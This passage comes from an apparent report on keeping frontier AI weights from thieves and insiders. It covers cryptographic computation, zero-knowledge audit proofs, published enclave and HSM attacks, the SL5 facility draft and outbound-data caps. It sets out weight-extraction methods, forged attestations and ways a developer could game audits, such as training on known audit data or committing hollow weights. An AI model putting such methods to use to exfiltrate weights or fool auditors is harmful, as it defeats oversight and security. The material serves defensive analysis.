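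Of the 62 systems, 55 also assume that every party is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Only 4 defend against a party that cheats. A cheating party could spoil the result, and in some protocols could learn secrets by sending malformed messages. Stronger protocols attach a hidden tag to each shared number so that the other parties notice a changed share and stop, but this adds substantially to an overhead that is already too high.

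Someone also has to split the weights into shares and, as with encryption, destroy the plain copy. In many two-party systems, the developer's server keeps the weights, and "model privacy" means hiding them from the customer. Those systems would suit an outside audit, but they don't keep the weights from the developer's own staff.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that needs much less computation but gives up the cryptographic guarantee. It divides a model's layers among many participants, during both training and use, so the whole file never exists. To stop anyone from collecting the pieces one by one, the participants keep changing how the pieces fit together. For example, one participant might start multiplying its output by 4 while the next starts dividing by 4. The model works as before, but an old copy of one piece no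 longer fits a new copy of the other. The actual scheme uses matrices instead of single numbers, and changing them every 30 seconds added 3 per cent to the running time of models with up to about a billion weights. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched pieces took at least 60 per cent of the data needed to train it from scratch. However, each participant sees its own layers unencrypted, and the scheme assumes that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the machines.

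### Proofs about a hidden model

When the computation is hidden, an auditor can't tell which model the developer ran. The developer could run a safer model for the test than the one it sells. Zero-knowledge proofs address this problem. The developer first publishes a commitment, which is a short string computed from the weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the developer cannot later match it to a different set. With each result, the developer supplies a proof that the result came from the committed weights.

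The earlier two-input layer, with weights (3, 1) and (−1, 4), shows how such a check can work. For the input (1, 2), the developer claims the outputs 5 and 7. The auditor picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, multiplies the outputs by them and adds the results, which gives 2×5 + 3×7 = 31. Combining the two rows of weights in the same way gives (3, 14), and applying these to the input gives 3×1 + 14×2, which is also 31. If the developer had claimed 5 and 8, the first total would have been 34 and the check would have failed. A single check of this kind could cover ten thousand outputs. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes how real proofs work backwards from the last layer to the first, replacing each claim with a claim about the layer before, until they reach the input and the committed weights. Random masks hide combinations such as (3, 14) from the auditor.

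An auditor can therefore learn, for example, that a committed model answered 830 of 1,000 questions correctly without seeing any weights. ZkAudit, a 2024 protocol, applied the idea to image classifiers and recommender systems, and also covered their training. The prover still needs the weights, so a proof doesn't remove anyone's access to them. If a company had locked its weights away, the proving program would have to run where the weights were kept.

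Proofs take much longer to make than to check. On a 192-core machine, Sanjaya and colleagues found that an earlier system needed 147.7 seconds to prove a GPT-2 computation that had taken less than a tenth of a second, and they cut this by a factor of up to 6.84. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), zkLLM was the first system to produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights, in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model and found that a proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.36 seconds to check.

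*Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per weight and token. zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second on an older GPU, and a newer system, FlashProve, takes 0.56 trillionths on an H100, counting only the weights that a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. At that rate, a proof covering 1,000 tokens from a model that used all of its trillion weights would take a little over nine minutes. This estimate is rough because such a model would not fit in one GPU's memory, but it puts proofs far closer to frontier scale than hidden computation is. The developer would also need to compute a commitment to the weights once for each version of the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that this takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, at which rate a trillion would take about a day and a half.

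Some systems save time by checking only a random part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run of this kind on a 70-billion-weight model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also samples, but it mainly aims to check the deployed floating-point computation itself, within a tolerance for rounding. Most proofs instead cover a whole-number copy of the model, which rounds differently and is only a close approximation of the model that customers use. Song's proof for a 0.6-billion-weight model took 450 seconds on a GPU. Under the default settings, a developer could get almost half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

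### What a valid proof leaves open

An audit can mislead even when its proof is correct. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, built by a developer who knew the audit data in advance, that scored over 99 per cent on that data and less than 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. Of the nine published audit schemes the paper examined, six were at least partly vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. The paper recommends choosing test data independently of the model and continuing to choose new data, since data the developer has seen is no longer independent. Ordinary zero-knowledge audits show the developer the questions, so each set can be used for only one audit.

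A more basic gap is that the committed weights need not be those of a serious, fully trained model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that a verifier accepts any set of committed weights that produces the stated output.

Faulty code is a further risk, because the proofs cover the protocol, not the program a company runs. Ma and colleagues warn that writing a separate routine for each non-linear step makes it easy to introduce subtle errors when numbers wrap around the modulus. Song checked many of the arguments for FlashProve-Next by computer but marks some parts as still open. Kanpak and Unat leave timing and memory side channels out of scope. Most designs also reveal the model's architecture and the length of the text.

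### Probes and steering on hidden activations

Several interpretability methods need little extra arithmetic. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results, which parties holding shares can do without exchanging messages. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which one party can do by adding the list to its own shares. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another, which the parties can do by copying the files that hold their shares. Gradients require much more computation, because the parties have to work backwards through every layer and multiply secret numbers at each step.

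Two experiments on encrypted inference, neither done for interpretability research, have already read and changed a model's activations. You et al. decrypted the activations from Llama 3's final layer and found a relative error of 0.00035, probably small enough for most probes. Kanpak and Unat's program writes new values into the encrypted activations at every token, the same kind of operation that steering needs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list many methods that an outside evaluator could use with access to activations, but consider homomorphic encryption far from ready for modern language models.

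The main difficulty is still how slowly the model runs. For a model with 8 billion weights, collecting activations for 10,000 prompts at 25.3 seconds each would occupy eight H100s for about 70 hours. At this speed, researchers could hardly keep adjusting their experiments as they usually do. Accuracy is a problem too. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues surveyed, only 7 ran the model exactly, and most of the others approximated its non-linear steps. A researcher might mistake a quirk of the approximation for a property of the model. Long and colleagues' scheme is fast enough, but its activations change form every 30 seconds, so a probe would have to change with them.

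Cryptography protects everything except the agreed result. A yes or no from a probe reveals very little, but a set of raw activations may reveal the weights themselves. In the two-input layer, for example, the input (1, 0) gives the activations 3 and −1, which are two of the four weights. Weights are much harder to recover from a real model's activations, but the parties still have to decide which results are safe to release, because a proof of security doesn't cover what the results reveal.

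The proofs themselves can leak weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents a method that takes milliseconds because the developer opens only a few randomly chosen activations for checking. Each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and contains the weights along the chosen path. One proof reveals a tiny part of a large model, which Casper and colleagues would probably consider harmless, but an auditor who asked for thousands would accumulate much more.

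### Splitting the key instead

Secret sharing takes little computation and storage when the secret is small. A company can encrypt the two terabytes of weights in the usual way and share only the 32-byte key, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 5 and any two of three officers should be able to recover it. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3x modulo 11. The officers receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 and 3. The first two officers can calculate that the line changes by 0 − 8, or 3 modulo 11, with each step. One step back from 8 gives 5, the key. A single officer knows only one point, and a line through it can have any value from 0 to 10 at x = 0, where the key is. To require three officers, the company uses a parabola instead of a line.

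Shamir's method takes a fraction of a second, however large the model is. An HSM that requires three cards still contains the whole key, but with Shamir's method no complete key exists until enough officers combine their shares. If too many of them lose their shares, neither the key nor the encrypted weights can be recovered.

Splitting the key among officers protects it only until they use it. A machine then has to combine their shares, and whoever controls that machine at that moment can copy the key. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each officer apply a share separately, so the officers' key is never in one place. But the machine that runs the model still decrypts the weights, so it needs an enclave.

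## Laboratory attacks on enclaves and security modules

Security researchers have tested how well enclaves keep people out by attacking commercial processors in the laboratory. Since September 2025 they have read memory that a processor had encrypted, extracted keys that sign attestations, and passed off rogue machines as trusted ones. None of these experiments copied a frontier model, but they show that the access an attacker needs ranges from a network connection to a few minutes alone with a server.

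Most of the attacks target Intel and AMD CPUs, whose enclaves Nvidia's GPUs rely on. The attacks cover Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, and Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which can protect a single program.

### Why encrypted memory can leak

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of the attacks to the deterministic encryption that Intel and AMD processors use for memory. With this kind of encryption, identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value as long as the key stays the same.

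Suppose a program keeps a yes or a no at one address, and the processor encrypts yes as 83 and no as 27. Someone recording the traffic sees 83, 83, 27, 83. They can't decrypt these numbers, but they can tell when the answer changed, and once they learn what one 83 stood for, they can read all the others.

Real processors encrypt 16 bytes at a time, which allows 2 to the 128th power different values. That is too many to list, so the method works only where a program stores one of a few predictable values. Programs that sign messages often do, because they look up numbers in a small table and the secret key determines which ones. Model weights are a much poorer target, and the researchers targeted keys instead. A 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations to guess.

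Intel's early enclaves, on personal computers, didn't have this problem because they encrypted data differently on each write, but they could protect only a small amount of memory. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel moved to the weaker method to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte for servers.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Three sets of attacks in the autumn of 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and the memory. All of them required physical access to the server and control of its software.

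Battering RAM, published in September by researchers from KU Leuven in Belgium, the University of Birmingham and other universities, describes an attack on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. The researchers used a board that cost less than 50 euros to access memory that the processor should have protected, and the attack leaves no trace. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) adds that on AMD machines an attacker could replay the state of another virtual machine to get past the attestation measurements. Intel and AMD had released software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, but KU Leuven says the new weakness is in the hardware and can't easily be fixed.

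WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted SGX on DDR4 servers by reading memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They used the attack against Phala and Secret, two blockchain networks that run private contracts inside enclaves. One server's key was enough to decrypt contract data across each network, because the other machines accepted anything signed with it.

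In October, Chuang and colleagues, from the same two universities, extended the work to DDR5, the memory in the latest servers, with an attack called TEE.fail. They spent under $1,000 on equipment that earlier work had priced at around $170,000, and they say a hobbyist could do the same. They extracted an attestation key covering both SGX and TDX from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as trusted.

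The AMD result was narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys from an OpenSSL program running inside an SEV-SNP machine, even though they had turned on ciphertext hiding, a newer AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. OpenSSL is a widely used cryptographic library, and its developers had written the program so that its timing would not depend on the key. AMD's own attestation key was safe from this method because, as *Two-Way Confidential VMs* explains, AMD signs attestations on a separate processor.

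AMD and Intel declined to treat these attacks as flaws. In its reply to Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD placed the attack outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the published list of attackers that the product should stop. After TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) again ruled out any mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept physical attacks of this type out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that an update could not change the encryption circuit in processors already sold. Software can add random data to each block so that values stop repeating, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that this is likely to be expensive.

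### What a stolen attestation key allows

Someone with a stolen attestation key can produce the signature and approved hashes that a key service checks before it releases the data key. Chuang and colleagues signed reports describing protected machines that did not exist, while the real software ran on an ordinary computer whose owner could read everything. These reports would pass all the service's checks, and it would send the data key to that computer.

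The attacker's computer can be anywhere. The stolen key has to come from a genuine Intel processor, but unless the service also checks the identity of the individual chip, it can come from one outside the developer's servers. A developer could therefore guard every machine it owns and still be vulnerable to an attack using a processor bought second-hand.

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's attestation without attacking a GPU. The researchers told SecurityWeek, in *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, that confidential virtual machines on the CPU are the "trust anchor" of Nvidia's system. After forging the CPU's report, the researchers could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. The attestation had a valid signature but described a GPU that was not running the workload. They got two applications accepted this way, one of them a chat interface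 for a language model, while the workload ran with no protection.

Chuang and colleagues report that some operators have since begun to check where a processor is, or to accept only processors on a list of those they know are in secure places. A frontier developer could make such a list fairly easily because it knows which servers it runs. The list would prevent an attacker from using a key stolen from an unlisted machine, but would not prevent someone from tampering with a listed one.

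### Old data in place of new

Server enclaves also lack freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version. The processor can check only that it encrypted the data. If a program overwrites a 5 with a 7 but the new value never reaches the memory chip, the program later reads back the 5 and continues without an error, because the old value still decrypts correctly.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, describes how earlier versions let the hypervisor save encrypted data and restore it later. SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which lists an owner for every page of memory, along with the kinds of access allowed. The table has no effect on an interposer, which works on the memory connection itself.

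*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrates an interposer attack that drops chosen memory writes. The team, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, used it to break protections in Intel TDX, server SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory. The attacker must control the server's software and have physical access to the machine once, for a few minutes. The earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory, which made it easier to notice. The DDRop interposer is small, runs at full speed and costs under $200.

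The most serious results were on TDX. The researchers read a victim machine's private memory. They also switched a victim into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted, and then restored the original settings so that it showed no sign of tampering. Finally, they started their own machine, which could run any software, and replaced its recorded hash with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed the false report with its genuine key.

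That last result is harder to contain than a stolen key, because the key never leaves the chip and the chip may well be on the developer's approved list. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers showed the first two results only under TDX's default setting. The forged report also works under TDX's optional stricter setting, called cryptographic integrity. De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about the attack before publishing it.

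### Attacks by whoever runs the server

A cloud administrator usually controls the hypervisor and can work remotely. An intruder who takes over the administrator's account has the same powers. TDX and SEV-SNP are mainly meant to keep both out, so their makers generally fix the flaws that successful software attacks exploit.

In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, published StackWarp, an attack on AMD processors from the first Zen generation to Zen 5. A malicious host could alter the value that marks where a program inside a protected machine keeps its temporary data. The researchers used this to recover a private key, get past a password check and run their own code with full privileges inside the protected machine. AMD had released fixes for its server processors in 2025.

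Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, followed in April. It interferes with how an AMD processor routes memory traffic while the server starts. Tom's Hardware reports that it gave a malicious host full read and write access to a protected machine's memory and let it forge the machine's attestation. The attack worked every time and required no physical access. AMD issued a fix.

In November an ETH Zurich team published Mior, an attack on a separate flaw in the same start-up process. The researchers got the processor to finish starting with part of the Reverse Map Table unset, which let them rewrite the table's protections. They read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and in another test made a malicious machine's attestation describe a harmless one. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and of the BIOS, the software that starts a server, along with an add-in device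 such as a graphics card, so someone who only rents a virtual machine could not carry it out. The team tested one Zen 5 processor and thinks that Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected. Mior is the third attack on that table in about 13 months, counting RMPocalypse in October 2025, which suggests that the start-up process has a deeper problem than any one bug.

The same month, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall, an attack that reads data an AMD processor leaves in its cache, a small store of recently used data. They say it builds on flaws that AMD had already tried to fix. They recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, but made the experiment easier by changing the machine's software to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead step through the program until the key appeared.

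The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD dates its first fixes for both attacks to 12 August. AMD planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers then have to get the update from their server's maker.

Partly because of such delays, an attestation also includes the firmware version, which lets a key service refuse any machine with old firmware. In May 2026, however, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives a different attestation key from that secret for each firmware version, so anyone who has the secret can calculate the key for a version the machine isn't running and sign a false report that the machine is up to date. Milan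 dates from 2021, and the result doesn't automatically apply to newer chips, but a developer that still uses Milan servers can't rely on the firmware version they report.

Intel has had its own software flaws. Google engineers reviewed version 1.5 of the firmware that manages TDX machines, and Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* counts five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses. Intel patched all five. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced more flaws in the same firmware, rated them high severity, and released updates.

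The chip makers are less willing to act on side channels, which reveal secrets through timing or patterns of memory use. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google showed in TDXRay that a malicious host can infer sensitive data by watching a TDX machine's memory use. Intel replied in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can prevent this if its programmers follow Intel's guidelines. AMD, in a reply also titled *TDXRay*, called the techniques known and out of scope and gave programmers similar advice. Following that advice means writing code whose memory use does not depend on secrets, which is common in cryptographic libraries but generally not done in AI software.

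Observing which memory addresses a program reads often reveals little about a model's weights, because many models read all of their weights in the same order for every token, whatever the weights' values. It can reveal more about the text being processed, because a tokenizer looks up different entries for different words. An auditor who wants to keep test questions secret from the company running the server therefore has more reason to worry about such side channels than the owner of the weights does.

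### Mistakes in the software around the enclave

WhatsApp's Private Processing is probably the best-known public case of a company using enclaves to keep an AI system's data from its own staff. It runs AI features on users' messages and is supposed to prevent Meta, WhatsApp's owner, from reading them. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the system before launch, and the firm found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

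Several of the flaws were gaps in what the attestation covered. For example, the system loaded some settings after computing the hashes, so anyone who controlled those settings could have changed how the program behaved without changing its attestation. Meta patched the serious flaws. Nobody had to break a processor to find them, and a developer that writes its own enclave software for weights could easily make similar mistakes.

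Attested TLS combines the usual encryption of internet traffic with an attestation, and is meant to ensure that a client is talking to the enclave whose report it has checked. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden later found that an attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine. None of the seven ways they tested of tying the report to the connection prevented this. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Private Processing among the affected systems. The underlying difficulty is that an attestation identifies the software but gives little information about which machine it is on, or where that machine is.

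### Signals from the weights themselves

A few researchers have tried to recover weights without first stealing a key. HyperTheft, from 2024, is the main example against an enclave. It exploited deterministic encryption on AMD's SEV machines and, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, "extracts model weights via ciphertext side channels". The attacker observes encrypted memory from the hypervisor and uses a second neural network to estimate the weights from patterns in the ciphertext. A model built from these estimates can behave much like the original, but the networks attacked were far smaller than a frontier language model. Ciphertext hiding now blocks the hypervisor's view if an operator turns it on.

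*Kraken* (2026) recovered weights by measuring the electromagnetic signals a GPU gives off as it calculates, using a sensor close to the chip. Earlier work of this kind had recovered weights from a GPU's general-purpose circuits. *Kraken* extended it to tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. The researchers also detected signals from a metre away, through glass, but they offer only an exploratory analysis of what leaks from language models at that distance.

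Neither experiment comes close to copying a frontier model. If an attacker could recover a thousand weights per second without error, a trillion weights would take about 32 years. The model would also run across dozens of GPUs at once, and their signals would mix. The studies still matter for a design that lets nobody read the weights, because they show that weights can leak from a chip even when all its access controls work. An attacker might also need only a small part of a model, or might learn its architecture. Stealing a 32-byte encryption key is a much quicker way to get the whole file.

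Rowhammer attacks repeatedly access one part of a memory chip, which can flip bits in a neighbouring part. This corrupts data and sometimes lets an attacker take over the machine. The attacks on Nvidia cards published in the spring of 2026 worked on GDDR6, a type of memory common in gaming and workstation cards. Nvidia had long recommended error-correcting memory as the defence, but *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that an attack called GPUThor threatens Nvidia workstation cards even with error correction. AI data centres mostly use chips such as the H100, which have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6, so these results do not directly apply to them.

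### Security modules and secure chips

Hardware security modules (HSMs) have a better reputation than enclaves, partly because they do much less. In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, of the cryptocurrency security company Ledger, presented attacks on an HSM from a maker they did not name, which supplies large banks and cloud providers. Some of the attacks required no password and gave them full control of the device, including all its keys and the administrators' credentials. They could also install altered firmware with a backdoor that survived later updates. The maker released fixes.

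These were ordinary programming errors in the code that handles commands. The attackers did not have to open the case to exploit them, so a tamper-resistant shell is no defence. Requiring three officers to approve an export doesn't help either if an attacker can take over the software that counts the approvals.

EUCLEAK, published in September 2024 by Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab, required physical access to the device. Roche recorded electromagnetic signals from a YubiKey 5, a small hardware key that people use to log in, and recovered its secret signing key, which let him clone the device. The weakness was in a cryptographic library by the chip maker Infineon, and it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification reviews at the highest levels. Infineon corrected the library, and Yubico, the YubiKey's maker, stopped using it in new products. Older YubiKeys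 cannot be updated. Officers who hold shares of a company's master key often keep those shares on similar devices, so the choice of device matters even when the HSM is secure.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

None of the attacks described so far break the underlying cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether attestation signatures are affected.

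The question is serious for enclaves because Intel's attestation keys use ECDSA, a very common signature method. The two companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, but ECDSA isn't one of those standards. Anyone who could forge its signatures by calculation would have the power that TEE.fail gave its discoverers, without physical access to a server. Intel already planned to add post-quantum cryptography to its confidential computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but this won't change the keys in processors that customers already own.

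### Guarded buildings and the people inside them

Intel and AMD answer the interposer attacks by saying, in effect, that the server's owner has to keep strangers away from it. This is a reasonable description of what they sell. *TEE Anchor* supports them, noting that somebody has to install an interposer on the machine itself, so a tightly guarded data centre is much harder to attack than a server in a hobbyist's home. The companies are also more flexible than their answer suggests. When researchers reported a physical attack that could run code on AMD's security processor, AMD said in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that it was outside the threat model but offered fixes anyway, the first in December 2025.

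The reply works well for a developer that only wants to keep weights from outsiders, but much less well for one that also wants to exclude the people who work in the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors among the people who could install their device. They also list tampering during delivery and access under legal compulsion. Guards let technicians in because technicians are employed to open servers and replace memory. Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

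A company can still make the attacks harder by giving physical access and software control to different people. All four interposer attacks require control of the server's software as well as a visit to the machine. Suppose 20 technicians can touch the servers and 20 administrators control the software, and each is 98 per cent likely to be honest, as in Nevo's example. If any of the 40 could steal the weights alone, the chance that at least one would is about 55 per cent. If a theft takes one dishonest person from each group, the chance that both groups contain one is about 11 per cent, and the two would also have to find each other. But if a foreign intelligence service has already taken over the software from outside, it needs only one dishonest technician, and the chance that there is one is 33 per cent.

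Dividing the work helps only if the company never leaves administrators alone with the machines, inspects new hardware before installing it, and checks for added parts after each repair. These are the methods of a guarded facility, and they depend on trust in guards and supervisors. An enclave reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and makes most thefts require physical work that others might notice. On the published evidence, however, it cannot by itself keep out a person who has the time and permission to open the server.

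No published experiment tests the chip maker as an attacker. Such a test is unnecessary because chip makers already control the keys that other attackers would have to steal. A developer can spread this risk across several suppliers but can't remove it. In the table, "cloud administrator" includes anyone who has taken over an administrator's account.

| Attacker | Published break | Target | What the attacker could obtain |
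|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Ledger, 2019 | An unnamed maker's HSM | All keys and administrators' credentials |
| Remote intruder | Diversion attacks, July 2026 | Attested connections | Data meant for a trusted enclave |
| Remote intruder able to run programs on the card | GPUThor, September 2026 | Nvidia workstation GPUs | Corruption of memory despite error correction |
| Cloud administrator | HyperTheft, 2024 | AMD SEV | Approximate weights of small networks |
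| Cloud administrator | StackWarp, January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | A private key; control of the protected machine |
| Cloud administrator | Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory contents; forged attestations |
| Cloud administrator | Milan key extraction, May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Root secret of the attestation key |
| Cloud administrator | Mior, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory contents; forged attestations |
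| Cloud administrator | Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | A disk-encryption key |
| Person in the data centre | Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Protected memory |
| Person in the data centre | WireTap, autumn 2025 | Intel SGX, DDR4 | An attestation key |
| Person in the data centre | TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | An Intel attestation key; signing keys on AMD |
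| Person in the data centre | DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | On TDX, memory contents and forged attestations |
| Person close to the device | EUCLEAK, 2024 | YubiKey 5 and other Infineon chips | A signing key |
| Person close to the device | *Kraken*, 2026 | Nvidia GPU tensor cores | Some weights |
| Chip maker | None | Intel, AMD and Nvidia products | Already controls the root keys and the firmware |

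## Research inside an isolated facility and limits on what may leave

Enclaves do not stop people who can open the servers, so a developer that wants to exclude those people also needs a guarded building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for such a building. The SL5 Task Force published it in March 2026 as version 0.1, a preliminary draft. The draft puts interpretability research in the most restricted part of the building, next to the weights, and limits how much data can leave.

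### The SL5 draft

The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion and access to a state's infrastructure. It mainly concerns a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Such a company would increasingly profit from using its best model internally, so it is easier to imagine isolating that model from the outside world.

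The draft calls for an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can cover several sites, joined by encrypted links. Each site must follow rules based on the US government's standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Customers cannot reach this network, so a company that also sold access to the same model would need another copy of the weights outside it, and a thief could target that copy instead.

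The network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated zones for every system that works directly on the most sensitive weights. A weight enclave is a group of machines in one building, so it is much larger than the processor enclaves that Intel and AMD sell. Training, fine-tuning and ordinary use of the model happen there, as does mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's internal computations. No network link may join two weight enclaves directly. Staff who need to move more data than the outbound limit allows must carry it on encrypted disks.

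The draft allows only tested, cryptographically signed code to run in a weight enclave and bans interactive coding there. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them from the top tier of a five-tier vetting scheme. Each company decides which operations count as sensitive, so the draft does not settle whether every interpretability experiment would need two approvals. Two authorised people must be present in the protected rooms at all times.

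Hardware also caps the rate at which data can leave a weight enclave. The cap is supposed to hold even if an attacker has defeated every other defence unnoticed. Together, these rules let some people work with the weights but are meant to stop any one person from taking them.

AI chips now on sale do not meet the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip itself to control who can read its memory and to check that code is signed, but Nvidia's Blackwell depends on the CPU's enclave for both. They also want protection against composition attacks, in which someone runs individually approved operations in a sequence that leaks protected data. A chip could accept only approved sequences of operations, or a developer could merge operations into larger units and check each unit as a whole. The draft leaves open whether these measures are feasible for interpretability research.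 This matters because researchers often choose the next operation only after seeing the result of the last one.

No developer is known to have built such a facility. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, writes that current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5. It thinks that on the present course, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches that level.

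The draft is evidence of what well-informed people think such a facility would need. Its acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but note that they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft cannot show that the measures would stop a state attacker, or how much research people could do under them. Important details are also missing, and the outbound cap has no number yet. The company's own security chief or site security manager would certify the building, but the authors are unsure how much assurance that gives.

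### A cap of 10 kilobytes per second

If a developer sets the cap at 10 kilobytes per second, at most 864 megabytes can leave in a day. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it out would take about 162 days. The imaginary trillion-weight model, at two terabytes, would take more than six years. Disguising the data wouldn't help a thief, because the cap applies to everything that leaves.

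The cap also blocks most raw research data. If the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers and each produces 8,192 activations per token, again at two bytes each, a single token generates about 1.3 megabytes of activations, which take over two minutes to send out. The activations for about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, take up as much space as the weights.

| What leaves the weight enclave | Size | Time at 10 kB per second |
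|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 140 GB | 162 days |
| One layer's activations for 10 million tokens | 164 GB | 190 days |
| All layers' activations for one token | 1.3 MB | 2 min 11 s |
| Probabilities of all 100,000 possible next tokens, at one position | 200 kB | 20 s |
| A probe's scores on 10,000 prompts | 40 kB | 4 s |
| The probe itself, for one layer | 16 kB | 1.6 s |

Researchers therefore have to analyse activations inside the weight enclave and send out only summaries. A probe and its scores are small enough to send out easily, but the probe has to be trained inside. Tools that learn from the activations of millions of tokens need a lot of storage and computing power there, so the company must provide chips for the research as well as for the model. All the researchers also share one outbound limit of 10 kilobytes per second.

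Thiergart and colleagues suggest similar ways to save bandwidth during ordinary use of a model, such as removing its written reasoning from responses before they leave the facility. But an auditor may want to read that reasoning, in which case the company would have to keep it inside and give the auditor a way to examine it there.

The 162-day figure assumes a thief sends the weights uncompressed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that a 1.5-billion-weight model can be compressed about 16-fold with little loss of ability. If the same held for the larger model, the time would fall to about ten days. The defender could lower the cap by the same factor, to 625 bytes per second. One token's activations would then take 35 minutes to leave, while the probe's 10,000 scores would take about a minute.

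A cap on outbound data slows a theft, but the delay helps only if someone notices the theft. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has a fixed chance of detecting the thief each day. At 1 per cent a day, the defender would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the thief within 162 days, but only about 10 per cent within ten days.

Legitimate outputs can also be made smaller, which would make a stricter cap more practical. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing any information. They also tested a method in which Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model asks the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer, so only ten bits need to leave the protected system. On easier tests, this corrected 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that Haiku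 had got wrong and a stronger model had solved. On harder tests, it corrected 7 to 38 per cent of such problems.

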